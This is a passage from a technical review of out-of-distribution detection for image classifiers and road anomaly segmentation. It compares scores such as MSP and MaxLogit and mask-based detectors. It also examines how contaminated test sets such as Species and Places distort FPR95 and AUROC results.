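| MSP | 28.0% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| ODIN | 33.1% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 10.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 5.5% |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 12.9% | 37.2% | 9.5% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 34.5% | 85.1% | 54.2% |

The first list did not include MaxLogit. The most similar method on it was ODIN, which did somewhat better than MSP but was still poor. Image resynthesis generates an image of the scene from the predicted labels and looks for places where it differs from the photograph.

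A random score's AUPR equals the share of scored pixels that are anomalous, which is about 14% in RoadAnomaly21 but only about 0.3% in RoadObstacle21. MSP's 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21 is therefore just twice the random level, while its 15.7% on RoadObstacle21 is about 50 times that level. Even so, few of its detections would count as objects. On RoadAnomaly21, at the most lenient level of 25%, MSP missed 204 of the 262 objects and raised 681 false alarms. Maximised entropy missed 85 and raised 413.

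### Training on outliers and classifying whole regions

Maximised entropy led because it was trained on outliers. The method takes a trained Cityscapes network and trains it further on MS-COCO images that contain no Cityscapes classes, pushing the softmax probabilities on those images towards an even spread. The anomaly score is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. The method was as fast as MSP in Chan and colleagues' timings and lowered mIoU by only about one point.

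Outlier training has succeeded in street scenes, although Zhang and colleagues knew of no such method that had succeeded on ImageNet-1K. A plausible reason is that the 19 street classes leave out most of the world's objects, which makes useful outliers easy to find. However, MS-COCO and RoadAnomaly21 both contain many animals, so a high score can partly reflect objects that the network was trained to treat as unfamiliar.

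Another major change was to stop judging pixels one at a time. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2024), in *Mask2Anomaly*, blame the pixel-by-pixel approach for uncertainty at object borders and for many other false alarms. They use a network that proposes whole regions, or masks, and classifies each region. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, give a formula for turning such an output back into pixel scores. If mask q covers pixel i to a degree m_q(i) between 0 and 1, and has probability c_q(k) of showing class k, the support for class k at that pixel is

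$$P_k(i) = \sum_q c_q(k)\, m_q(i)$$

and the anomaly score is 1 minus the largest P_k(i). Mu and colleagues call this MSP, but it lacks the main weakness of ordinary softmax confidence, because the support at a pixel doesn't have to add up to 1. If the road mask covers a dog's pixels to a degree of 0.1 and the person mask to 0.15, the support for every class is low and the anomaly score is at least 0.75. A detector called RbA follows the same logic. As *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes it, RbA treats a region as an outlier if all the known classes reject it.

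Scores have risen greatly since 2021. The table shows some of the results from Mu and colleagues' comparison. PEBAL is an older pixel-based method that trains with the energy score, and RbA and UNO build on mask networks.

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 AP | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | Fishyscapes Lost & Found AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 49.1% | 40.8% | 5.0% | 12.7% | 45.1% | – |
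| RbA | 90.9% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 0.5% | 85.4% | 70.8% |
| UNO | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% | 88.5% | 74.8% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 0.07% | 90.2% | – |
| PixOOD | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% | 94.1% | 77.8% |

No detector is best on every benchmark. PixOOD is best on Road Anomaly and Lost & Found but far behind on RoadAnomaly21, even though RoadAnomaly21 was developed from Road Anomaly. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost & Found to its use of scene layout, which helps less with very small, isolated obstacles.

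Some recent gains come from cleaning up a pixel map rather than from a better pixel score. *OoDDINO* (2025) describes a multi-level system that uses RPL, an outlier-trained pixel method, as its baseline and raises the AP on Lost & Found from 70.6% to 93.1%. Mu and colleagues object that such systems are too slow for a car because they pass each image through several large models.

Mu and colleagues also argue that networks trained on pasted outliers learn to detect unusual textures. But a traffic cone that is harmless at the roadside is dangerous in the lane, even though it looks the same. They therefore moved ordinary background objects from Cityscapes onto the road and trained on more than 6,000 such images. This changes the task somewhat, since the object may be familiar and only its position wrong. Scores for unfamiliar classes, such as MaxLogit, aren't designed to detect familiar objects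 in the wrong place.

Now that AP exceeds 90% on the older datasets, researchers have started to build harder ones. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, which adds varied weather and more complex driving scenes. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) uses video, because an obstacle in one frame will probably still be there in the next. Other datasets use 3D data. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists one called Spotting the Unexpected, and *DriveOSS* (2026) introduces another, along with a benchmark.

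Plain MaxLogit is now a baseline in this field and not a competitive detector. In Jung and colleagues' tests it had an AP of 24.4% on Road Anomaly and 18.8% on Lost & Found, against 96.4% and 93.6% for PixOOD. That gap overstates the weakness of the score, because the networks have also improved. LARAD uses a large vision transformer with broad pretraining, where Jung and colleagues used a ResNet-101. Mu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include MaxLogit on the newer network, so it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the network. Newer systems still use simple confidence scores. LARAD computes 1 minus the largest class support at every pixel and runs its more elaborate anomaly search only where that value is high.

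## Do the large test sets contain only unfamiliar images?

It is hard to assemble a large set of images that are strictly OOD for ImageNet-1K, meaning they show nothing from any training class. The dataset has 1,000 classes, including plates, poles, T-shirts, seashores and more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many ordinary photographs show at least one of these classes. A street-scene network is trained on only 19 classes, so most objects are new to it.

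Most researchers started from existing collections and picked classes whose names were missing from the ImageNet-1K list. Huang and Li chose four sets in 2021 that many later papers use. One has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species from iNaturalist. Two show scenes, one from SUN and the other from 50 Places categories that Huang and Li considered absent from ImageNet-1K. The fourth, Textures, has 5,640 images that each show one of 47 patterns, such as striped or bubbly.

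Other sets come from ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-1K classes and thousands more. The simplest approach is to remove the 1,000 training classes and treat the rest as OOD. ImageNet-O has 2,000 such images, chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to a known class. Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 "hard" and 1,000 "easy" classes for the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) using distances in WordNet, the tree of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. These sets rely on class names, whereas human labellers judged each of the 17,632 images in OpenImage-O individually.

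Zhang and colleagues combined several of these sets in OpenOOD v1.5. For ImageNet, its near-OOD group contains SSB-hard and a newer set, NINCO, and its far-OOD group contains the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O.

### What a manual check found

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the common sets and counted those that showed an ImageNet-1K object. They left unclear images out of the count.

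| Test set | Source | Images showing a training class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene photographs | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | An earlier ImageNet release | 26.9% |
| Textures | Pattern photographs | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
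| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

With 400 images, sampling error is about ±5 points near the top of the table and ±1.5 points at the bottom, which is too small to explain the large differences.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ID contamination. In the first, categorical contamination, the source class itself overlaps with a training class. For example, the hayfield category in Places overlaps with the hay class in ImageNet-1K, and the rainbow lorikeet class in ImageNet-21K overlaps with ImageNet-1K's lorikeet class. Some overlaps don't show up in the WordNet tree. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any breed there, but most of its pictures show German shepherds.

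Incidental contamination occurs when an image from a new class also contains a familiar object. For example, a photograph of the sky contains an aeroplane, a table knife lies next to a plate, or the stripes in a "striped" texture belong to a zebra. Comparing class names can't detect these cases. This may be why SSB-easy is more contaminated than SSB-hard, since distance in WordNet doesn't measure what else is in the photograph.

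To remove overlap with the training classes, the paper introducing ViM, a later detector, excluded four patterns from Textures: bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled. About 20% of the remaining images still showed a training class.

The data used to fit a detector can have a related fault. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes tests in which a class is labeled OOD even though its images remain in that data. This overlap can reverse the detector's scores.

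### Why contamination can favour the worse detector

Suppose a test set has 1,000 supposedly OOD images, but 600 of them contain a training class, roughly the proportion in Places. Each detector uses a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ID images. A perfect detector would accept the same share of the 600, which is 570 images, and reject the 400 that are really OOD. The benchmark would count those 570 as errors, giving a measured FPR95 of 57%.

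A weaker detector overlooks half of the familiar objects, so it accepts only 300 of the 600 images that contain them. It also wrongly accepts 80 of the 400 new images. Its measured FPR95 is 380/1,000, or 38%, which looks much better than the perfect detector's 57%. On the 400 new images alone, however, the weaker detector's error rate is 20% and the perfect detector's is 0%.

AUROC has the same problem. The perfect detector correctly ranks the 40% of test images that are new every time, but it is no better than chance when comparing one ID image with another. Its AUROC is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%.

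Bitterwolf and colleagues show real cases of this. In an image of a flying fox, a bat that is not on the ImageNet-1K list, a ViT correctly identified the oranges in the background. Its confidence was high enough for MSP to accept the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. A ResNet-50 misclassified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low, so MSP rejected the image, which the benchmark counts as a success.

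Real detectors behave somewhat differently from the perfect one in the example. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 25.3% on Places for the best of 21 detectors used with EVA-02, a large and accurate vision transformer. If about 59.5% of the images contain a familiar object, that detector must have rejected more than half of those images. Many of the objects are probably small, partly hidden or in the background. So contamination raises the measured error, but by less than the ID share would suggest.

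### What the audit means for the original Species result

Hendrycks and colleagues built Species to test classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, whereas the audit compared it with ImageNet-1K. This doesn't rescue the original test. ImageNet-21K includes the ImageNet-1K classes, so an image that shows one of the 1,000 isn't new to the larger classifier either. The true overlap could be higher than 57%, because the audit didn't look for the other 20,000 or so classes. (It could also be somewhat lower if the cleaned version of ImageNet-21K used in the experiments lacked some of the 1,000.)

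More direct evidence comes from the 35 classes that Bitterwolf and colleagues later took from Species for their own test set. They used a classifier to help compare each class with ImageNet-21K, and most had a counterpart there, including octopus, tapir, cuttlefish, paper wasp and bat. They didn't choose the classes at random, so the proportion may be different for all 1,316 species, but Species clearly overlaps with ImageNet-21K.

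MaxLogit's near-chance results on the animal groups could therefore mean either that it failed to detect new animals or that nearly all the animals were already known. Even a perfect detector would score about 50% in the second case. The original result can't distinguish between these explanations without the share of in-distribution images in each group.

However, contamination doesn't always go with low scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that the fungi largely coincide with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom", but MaxLogit separated the fungi from ID images much better than it separated the animals. A picture can belong to a class and still look unlike most of that class's training images.

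In the dispute over pretrained transformers, Hendrycks and colleagues objected that the supposedly unfamiliar CIFAR classes overlapped with ImageNet-21K, and they offered Species as a cleaner test. But Species also overlaps with ImageNet-21K, so the ViT's poor score on it is weak evidence about how transformers handle truly new classes.

MaxLogit probably still has an advantage over MSP once the contaminating images are removed, and those images may have hidden part of it. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ImageNet-1K classifiers on their 400 Species images before and after cleaning. The table gives FPR95, the share of supposedly OOD images accepted as in-distribution.

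| Network | MSP, before | MaxLogit, before | MSP, after | MaxLogit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 384 pixels | 65.8% | 65.2% | 41.9% | 33.7% |
| ViT, 224 pixels | 66.2% | 65.5% | 40.7% | 35.5% |
| DeiT3, 384 pixels | 72.8% | 72.8% | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| DeiT3, 224 pixels | 73.2% | 72.0% | 53.5% | 48.3% |

MaxLogit was at most 1.2 points better than MSP before cleaning, and 5 to 8 points better on all four networks afterwards. This shows that a contaminated test set can make two detectors look almost equal when they are not. The 5 to 8 points aren't a general estimate of the gain, because only 172 images remained and all four networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

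### NINCO and the effect of cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter good enough for the job would already solve the detection problem. They therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

The researchers first chose classes that seemed difficult, varied and absent from ImageNet-1K, using WordNet definitions, the iNaturalist taxonomy and Wikipedia. Of the 64 classes, 35 come from Species. The others come from collections of food, scenes, household objects and nursing-home equipment, or from new web searches. The researchers then inspected every image themselves instead of paying crowd workers. They removed an image if any part of a training-class object was visible, if they were unsure, or if the OOD object itself was missing, as in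 photographs showing only an animal's tracks.

The software displayed a ViT's five best guesses beside each image to help the checkers remember the 1,000 classes. This is sensible but could introduce a slight bias, because the checkers are more likely to notice a familiar object if the ViT has named it. The cleaning may therefore remove more of the images that similar networks would have accepted.

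NINCO isn't a random sample of unfamiliar images either, and Bitterwolf and colleagues say that no such sample is possible. Some of its classes are very close to training classes. Their best detector, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as familiar. Networks often confuse these seals with the training class "sea lion". A ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the same images correctly. The images therefore show enough detail to tell the two animals apart, but a network that wasn't trained to do so tends to miss the difference.

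Bitterwolf and colleagues also released the 2,715 images from the older sets that passed the audit. Rozumnyi and colleagues used them to measure how cleaning the test sets changed EVA-02's results, again taking the best of 21 detectors for each set.

| Test set | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% |
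| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Averaged over all 11 sets, FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images each, and choosing the best detector separately for each makes the figures slightly optimistic. But the drops on Species and SSB-easy are far too large for these limitations to explain.

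Cleaning also changed the sets' relative difficulty. SSB-easy was harder than ImageNet-O before cleaning and easier afterward. OpenOOD v1.5 sorted its ImageNet sets into near and far by how badly detectors did on them, so contamination could have put a set in the near group. SSB-hard seems to belong there anyway, since it was still the second hardest of the 11 after cleaning. But its full version remains heavily contaminated, so a near-OOD average over SSB-hard and NINCO combines two quite different kinds of test.

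The original ImageNet-1K experiments with MaxLogit came before this cleaning. They used Textures and scenes from Places365, two sources that the audit found contaminated. The reported gain of about 4 points on photographs was therefore measured on a mixture of new and familiar objects.

Even if a test set contains no training classes, its images may be familiar to a network from pretraining. *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that this can inflate detection scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for this effect by separating the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K from those that don't. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K didn't help noticeably more on the overlapping classes. The comparison is rough, because some networks without that pretraining also scored quite differently on the two groups.

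### Unfamiliar images inside ImageNet

The ID images in these tests have labeling errors too. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that ImageNet's original annotators saw an image with one proposed label and only had to confirm it, rather than choose between similar classes. An annotator who was shown a tuba and asked whether it was a French horn might have said yes.

Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 6% of validation labels are wrong, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) puts the share at about 20%. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) and found that recent classifiers had improved much less on them than on the original labels.

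The most thorough revision so far is ReImageNet, from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 validation images with help from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed more than one label, and 1,886 images (3.8%) contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

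These images make FPR95 stricter than it appears. A detector that correctly rejects all of the 3.8% must accept 95/96.2, or 98.8%, of the images that really are ID to accept 95% of all those labelled ID. This requires a threshold low enough to include most of the hardest familiar images, which also lets in more OOD images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues used such errors to build a new test set, Fi-ImageNet-1K. They started with 2,597 images that ReImageNet had left without a class. (This is more than the 1,886 above, and it includes 2,123 images marked only as "uncertain".) For each image, their annotators had five kinds of evidence:

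- a description written by GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the training classes that another model ranked as most similar
- the classes that people often confuse with the original label

Two annotators independently labeled each image as OOD, ID, or ambiguous. They could choose OOD only if they could name the object and no training class was visible anywhere in the picture. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image got a label only if all three agreed.

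The final count was 655 OOD images, 962 that showed a training class, and 980 that were too ambiguous to use. The OOD images cover 522 different things. The annotators marked 358 of them as close relatives of the original class, such as a concert tuba labelled as a French horn or a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. The others include a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a small waterfall labelled "valley".

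This set's images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so detectors have less chance to succeed by using differences in source website or photographic style. But the images are an unusual selection, because people had already judged each one to belong to a training class. Results on them measure performance on the hardest cases and don't estimate the error rate on ordinary unfamiliar images.

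Many of these images may also be well within the distribution of the training images, even though their subjects are not on the list of class names. ImageNet's makers collected the training set by the same process, so it probably contains similar mistakes. A network trained on some tubas labelled "French horn" is unlikely to treat a tuba as unfamiliar.

### How detectors did on Fi-ImageNet-1K

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised networks, each with 21 post-hoc detectors. The best combination paired DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that first rescales all feature vectors to the same length. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, it still accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. Extending the test to 30 networks didn't produce a better result.

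EVA-02's best FPR95 was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 48.2% on ImageNet-1K-OOD, the hardest of the older sets. The table compares MSP and MaxLogit with the best detector for each network.

| Network | MSP, FPR95 | MaxLogit, FPR95 | Best of 21, FPR95 | MSP, AUROC | MaxLogit, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 87.0% | 80.2% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 73.6% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
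| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 73.7% | 72.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 71.5% | 67.8% | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| ViT-B | 78.3% | 74.4% | 69.0% | 75.5% | 78.6% |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 72.1% | 68.7% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| EVA-02-L | 70.5% | 67.8% | 65.0% | 74.4% | 72.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 71.6% | 64.4% | 75.3% | 79.4% |

MaxLogit had a lower FPR95 than MSP on seven of the eight networks, and its average was 4.5 points lower. The exception was ResNet-50, the type of network used in the original ImageNet-1K experiments. The two scores were nearly tied on AUROC, with MaxLogit ahead on three networks, behind on four and equal on one.

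The look-alike argument may explain this difference. FPR95 depends heavily on the ID images with the lowest scores. With MSP, these include images that could belong to several similar classes, which lowers the threshold. MaxLogit could raise the scores of those images without improving the ranking of most others. Nobody has checked this on the individual images.

On average, MaxLogit was about 4 points behind the best detector. This gap overstates its disadvantage, because the comparison uses the test results to pick the best detector separately for each network. With 655 images, the sampling error of each FPR95 is also up to 3.9 points either way, so the set can show that the leading detectors all do badly but can't reliably rank them.

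The abstract of the paper gives a different limit. It says that no combination reached an FPR95 below 51%, which seems to conflict with 64.4%. The lower figure comes from models that match images to text and had no training on ImageNet labels. With these models, one can add the names of things outside the training list, known as negative labels. If a(x, t) is the exponential of the similarity between image x and text t, divided by a small constant, the score is

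$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x, t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x, t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x, \hat{t}_m)}$$

where the t_c are the 1,000 class names and the t̂_m are the negative labels. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "French horn" and 0.32 to "concert tuba", and all other similarities are far lower. With the constant of 0.01 that Rozumnyi and colleagues used, the tuba's term is e², or about 7.4 times as large. The score is then about 0.12, and the detector can reject the image.

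Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused neighbours of each training class, which gave about 19,600 negative labels. With these labels, SigLIP2-g reached an FPR95 of 51.3%, and adding more general words from WordNet brought it to 51.2%. This is the best result of any kind, compared with 64.4% for the best supervised network with a post-hoc detector.

They also tried using the correct names of the 522 things in the test set as the negative labels. SigLIP2-g then accepted only 6.0% of the OOD images. This shows that the model can distinguish these images when given the right names, but a usable detector wouldn't have those names in advance. Even the 51% result may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because GPT-5.4 both supplied the negative labels and helped the annotators name the images.

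### Who decides that an image is outside the list?

The two clean test sets depend on people agreeing about which images show a training class, but people often disagree. ReImageNet's annotators, who were trained and had spent months working with the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, marked 474 images as showing none of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked these images and found a training class in 197 (42%).

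Part of the trouble is that each ImageNet class has a set of supposed synonyms that don't always mean the same thing. One class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean orangutan only. A Sumatran orangutan fits the first name but not the second. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it fits none of the names, so they leave out images of Sumatran orangutans. This makes the test fairer, since many training images also fit only some of the names of their class.

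Another difficulty is deciding how closely to search each image. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object. In a picture of a fountain, this meant labelling a distant person's T-shirt and sock, both of which are ImageNet-1K classes. Volkov and colleagues dropped this rule because the labels depended on how long each annotator searched, and instead asked for only the objects that a viewer notices immediately. Under the strict definition used for NINCO, the sock is enough to disqualify the image as OOD.

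A more permissive definition would count an image as OOD if its main subject is new, whatever is in the background. The flying fox with oranges behind it would then be OOD, and the ViT's confident acceptance of it would be an error. This definition seems right for a system that identifies the animal in a photograph, because "orange" is a useless answer. The strict definition fits better if the system searches photographs for any known object, since "orange" is then correct.

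The strict definition is better for comparing detectors because it doesn't penalise a detector for recognising a familiar object that is in the image, and nobody has to decide which object is the main one. However, it excludes all images that mix familiar and unfamiliar things, which are common outside benchmarks. MaxLogit is predictably weak on these images, and clean sets such as NINCO can't be used to measure how often it fails on them. That would require a separate set of mixed images, with labels that identify the object the system was supposed to judge.

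## Does the maximum logit detect new classes, altered images or the classifier's own mistakes?

Even when a test set contains no objects from the training classes, a detector can score higher by picking up differences in photographic style. This can happen with NINCO and OpenImage-O, because their images come from outside ImageNet. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to show new classes in images that look like ImageNet's.

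They started with a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected by the same process as those of ImageNet-1K. They removed the 1,000 training classes and everything directly above or below them in WordNet. They also removed organisms, because WordNet classifies them unreliably (it doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore"), although some classes of people, such as nurses and astronauts, remain in the final list. Another filter removed classes that are only arguably new. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect learn to tell animals from vehicles, which makes a cat closer to an unusual example of a known class than to a new one.

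Removing organisms left 5,074 candidate classes. Comparing each with all 1,000 training classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues looked only at candidates that share a direct parent with a training class. For example, "oven" and the training class "microwave" are both kitchen appliances. This left 13,831 pairs to check. They dropped classes such as "viola", which people can hardly tell from a violin without seeing both, and "aqualung", whose pictures mostly show scuba divers, a training class. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including tacos, thermometers and trampolines.

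Choosing the classes took 20 hours. A final review of the images took six hours, less than a second per image, so some photographs with a familiar object in the background probably remain. The method also selected close relatives of the training classes, which makes the set difficult regardless of photographic style. ImageNet-OOD is therefore a near-OOD test as well as a test with matched images.

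### MaxLogit's lead shrinks to less than a point

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROCs for six of the scores. For failure detection, the images to flag include in-distribution images that the network misclassifies.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, OpenImage-O | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
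|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 90.0% | 86.9% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| MaxCosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 88.7% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 88.3% | 81.0% |

MaxLogit beat MSP by 3.3 points on OpenImage-O but by only 0.7 points on ImageNet-OOD. ASH-B, a detector that modifies the penultimate features, beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. No score beat MSP by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD, and MSP was the best of the nine scores at failure detection on both datasets.

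Yang and colleagues attribute the shrinking leads to the difference in the images' appearance. Among the images on which detectors disagreed most, they found that ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to flag pictures with text. They didn't report the same analysis for MaxLogit. Its lead could also have shrunk because the new classes in ImageNet-OOD are closer to the training classes. In the ResNet-50 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, MaxLogit was 4.3 points ahead of MSP on the far-OOD sets and 0.4 points ahead on the near-OOD sets, which fits either explanation. Testing on a set with equally close classes but photographs from another source would help separate the two explanations.

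### Which images does MaxLogit rank differently?

Strangely, MaxLogit beats MSP at one task on ImageNet-OOD but loses at the other. The two tasks differ only on misclassified ID images, so Yang and colleagues separated the ID images the network classified correctly from those it misclassified.

| How often the first image scores higher | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID image against new-class image | 86.9% | 86.3% |
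| Misclassified ID image against new-class image | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correctly classified against misclassified ID image | 86.4% | 77.7% |

MaxLogit is no better than MSP at separating new classes from images that the network classifies correctly. Its advantage is that it ranks the misclassified images higher. If a is the network's accuracy, the AUROC for new-class detection is a weighted average of the first two rows:

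$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

At 76% accuracy, which is typical of a ResNet-50, this gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for MaxLogit. Relative to MSP, the correctly classified images lower MaxLogit's overall figure by about 0.5 points and the misclassified ones raise it by 1.7, so all of the improvement comes from images that the network gets wrong.

The same images explain the loss in failure detection. At that accuracy, the network misclassifies about 12,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and these must be flagged along with the 31,807 new-class images. Weighting the first and last rows by these counts gives 86.8% for MSP and 83.9% for MaxLogit. MaxLogit's deficit would be 0.6 points if every image to be flagged showed a new class, and 8.7 points if all of them were mistakes on known classes.

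An example with six images shows both effects. Suppose the two scores rank the images in the same order, except for a photograph of a malamute, a sled dog that the network labels as a husky.

| Rank | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teapot, labelled correctly | Teapot, labelled correctly |
| 2 | Volcano, labelled correctly | Volcano, labelled correctly |
| 3 | Taco (new class) | Malamute, labelled as husky |
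| 4 | Lemon, labelled correctly | Taco (new class) |
| 5 | Thermometer (new class) | Lemon, labelled correctly |
| 6 | Malamute, labelled as husky | Thermometer (new class) |

For new-class detection, there are four ID images and two OOD images, which make eight pairs. MSP ranks five of them correctly and MaxLogit seven, for AUROCs of 62.5% and 87.5%. For failure detection, the three correctly labelled images should score above the other three, which makes nine pairs. MSP ranks eight of them correctly and MaxLogit seven, for AUROCs of 89% and 78%. Switching from MSP to MaxLogit did not change how the taco or the thermometer ranked against any correctly labelled image.

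The look-alike argument is about images like the malamute. MaxLogit ranks it higher, which is the intended benefit when looking for new classes, since a malamute isn't new. But the higher rank is a fault when trying to catch errors, because the network is more likely to be wrong when two similar classes compete. From the same argument, one might also expect a gain on correctly classified images with close rivals. If there is one, something else must cancel it, because correctly classified images as a group did slightly worse.

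Yang and colleagues' figures for OpenImage-O suggest that only part of MaxLogit's lead over MSP on that set comes from ranking misclassified ID images higher, though they conclude more broadly that newer detectors improve on older benchmarks only in this way. In failure detection, MaxLogit trailed MSP by 0.8 points on OpenImage-O and by 2.8 on ImageNet-OOD. The misclassified ID images are the same in both tests, and they should weigh more with OpenImage-O because it has fewer new-class images. The deficit can be so small there only if MaxLogit was roughly 2 points or more better than MSP at separating correctly classified images from those in OpenImage-O. This advantage could come from the new classes themselves or from the different look of the photographs.

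The errors that Volkov and colleagues found in the ImageNet labels complicate the failure-detection results too. Some of the network's supposed mistakes must be correct answers, and a detector should give those a high score. Repeating the split with corrected labels would show how much of MaxLogit's deficit remains.

### Altered images of known classes

Three other datasets show ImageNet-1K classes in unusual forms. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other corruptions to ordinary photographs. ImageNet-R has 30,000 cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches. When the task is to detect new classes, all of these images count as ID.

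In the table, AUROC is the chance that an image from the listed dataset scores higher than one from ImageNet-OOD. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified images that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD.

| ID images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit | Correct but rejected, MSP | Correct but rejected, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet-1K | 79.8% | 80.5% | 18.0% | 17.8% |
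| ImageNet-C | 55.5% | 52.3% | 53.6% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 48.0% | 40.4% | 41.9% | 58.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4% | 41.0% | – | – |

With MaxLogit, a sketch of a known class usually gets a lower score than a photograph of a new one, so the AUROC is below 50%. This is only partly a fault, because the networks misclassify many of the altered images and a low score is then a useful warning. The rejection figures are harder to excuse because they include only images that the network labels correctly. Each rejection is therefore an error whether the goal is to detect new classes or the classifier's mistakes, and MaxLogit makes clearly more of these errors than MSP.

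The familiarity hypothesis may explain this. A sketch of a dog has no fur texture, so it activates fewer of the features that count towards "dog", and the top logit falls. MSP can stay high if the other logits fall too. Suppose the top two logits are 20 and 5, the others are far below, and an alteration halves the top two to 10 and 2.5. MSP drops only from nearly 1 to 0.9994, while MaxLogit drops from 20 to 10.

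One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows this. A ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich in a photograph with about 100% confidence, and with 98% after they zoomed in. The original image scored higher than 99% of ImageNet-OOD under both MSP and the energy score. The zoomed image scored higher than 95% of the set under MSP but only 84% under energy. This is a single image, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

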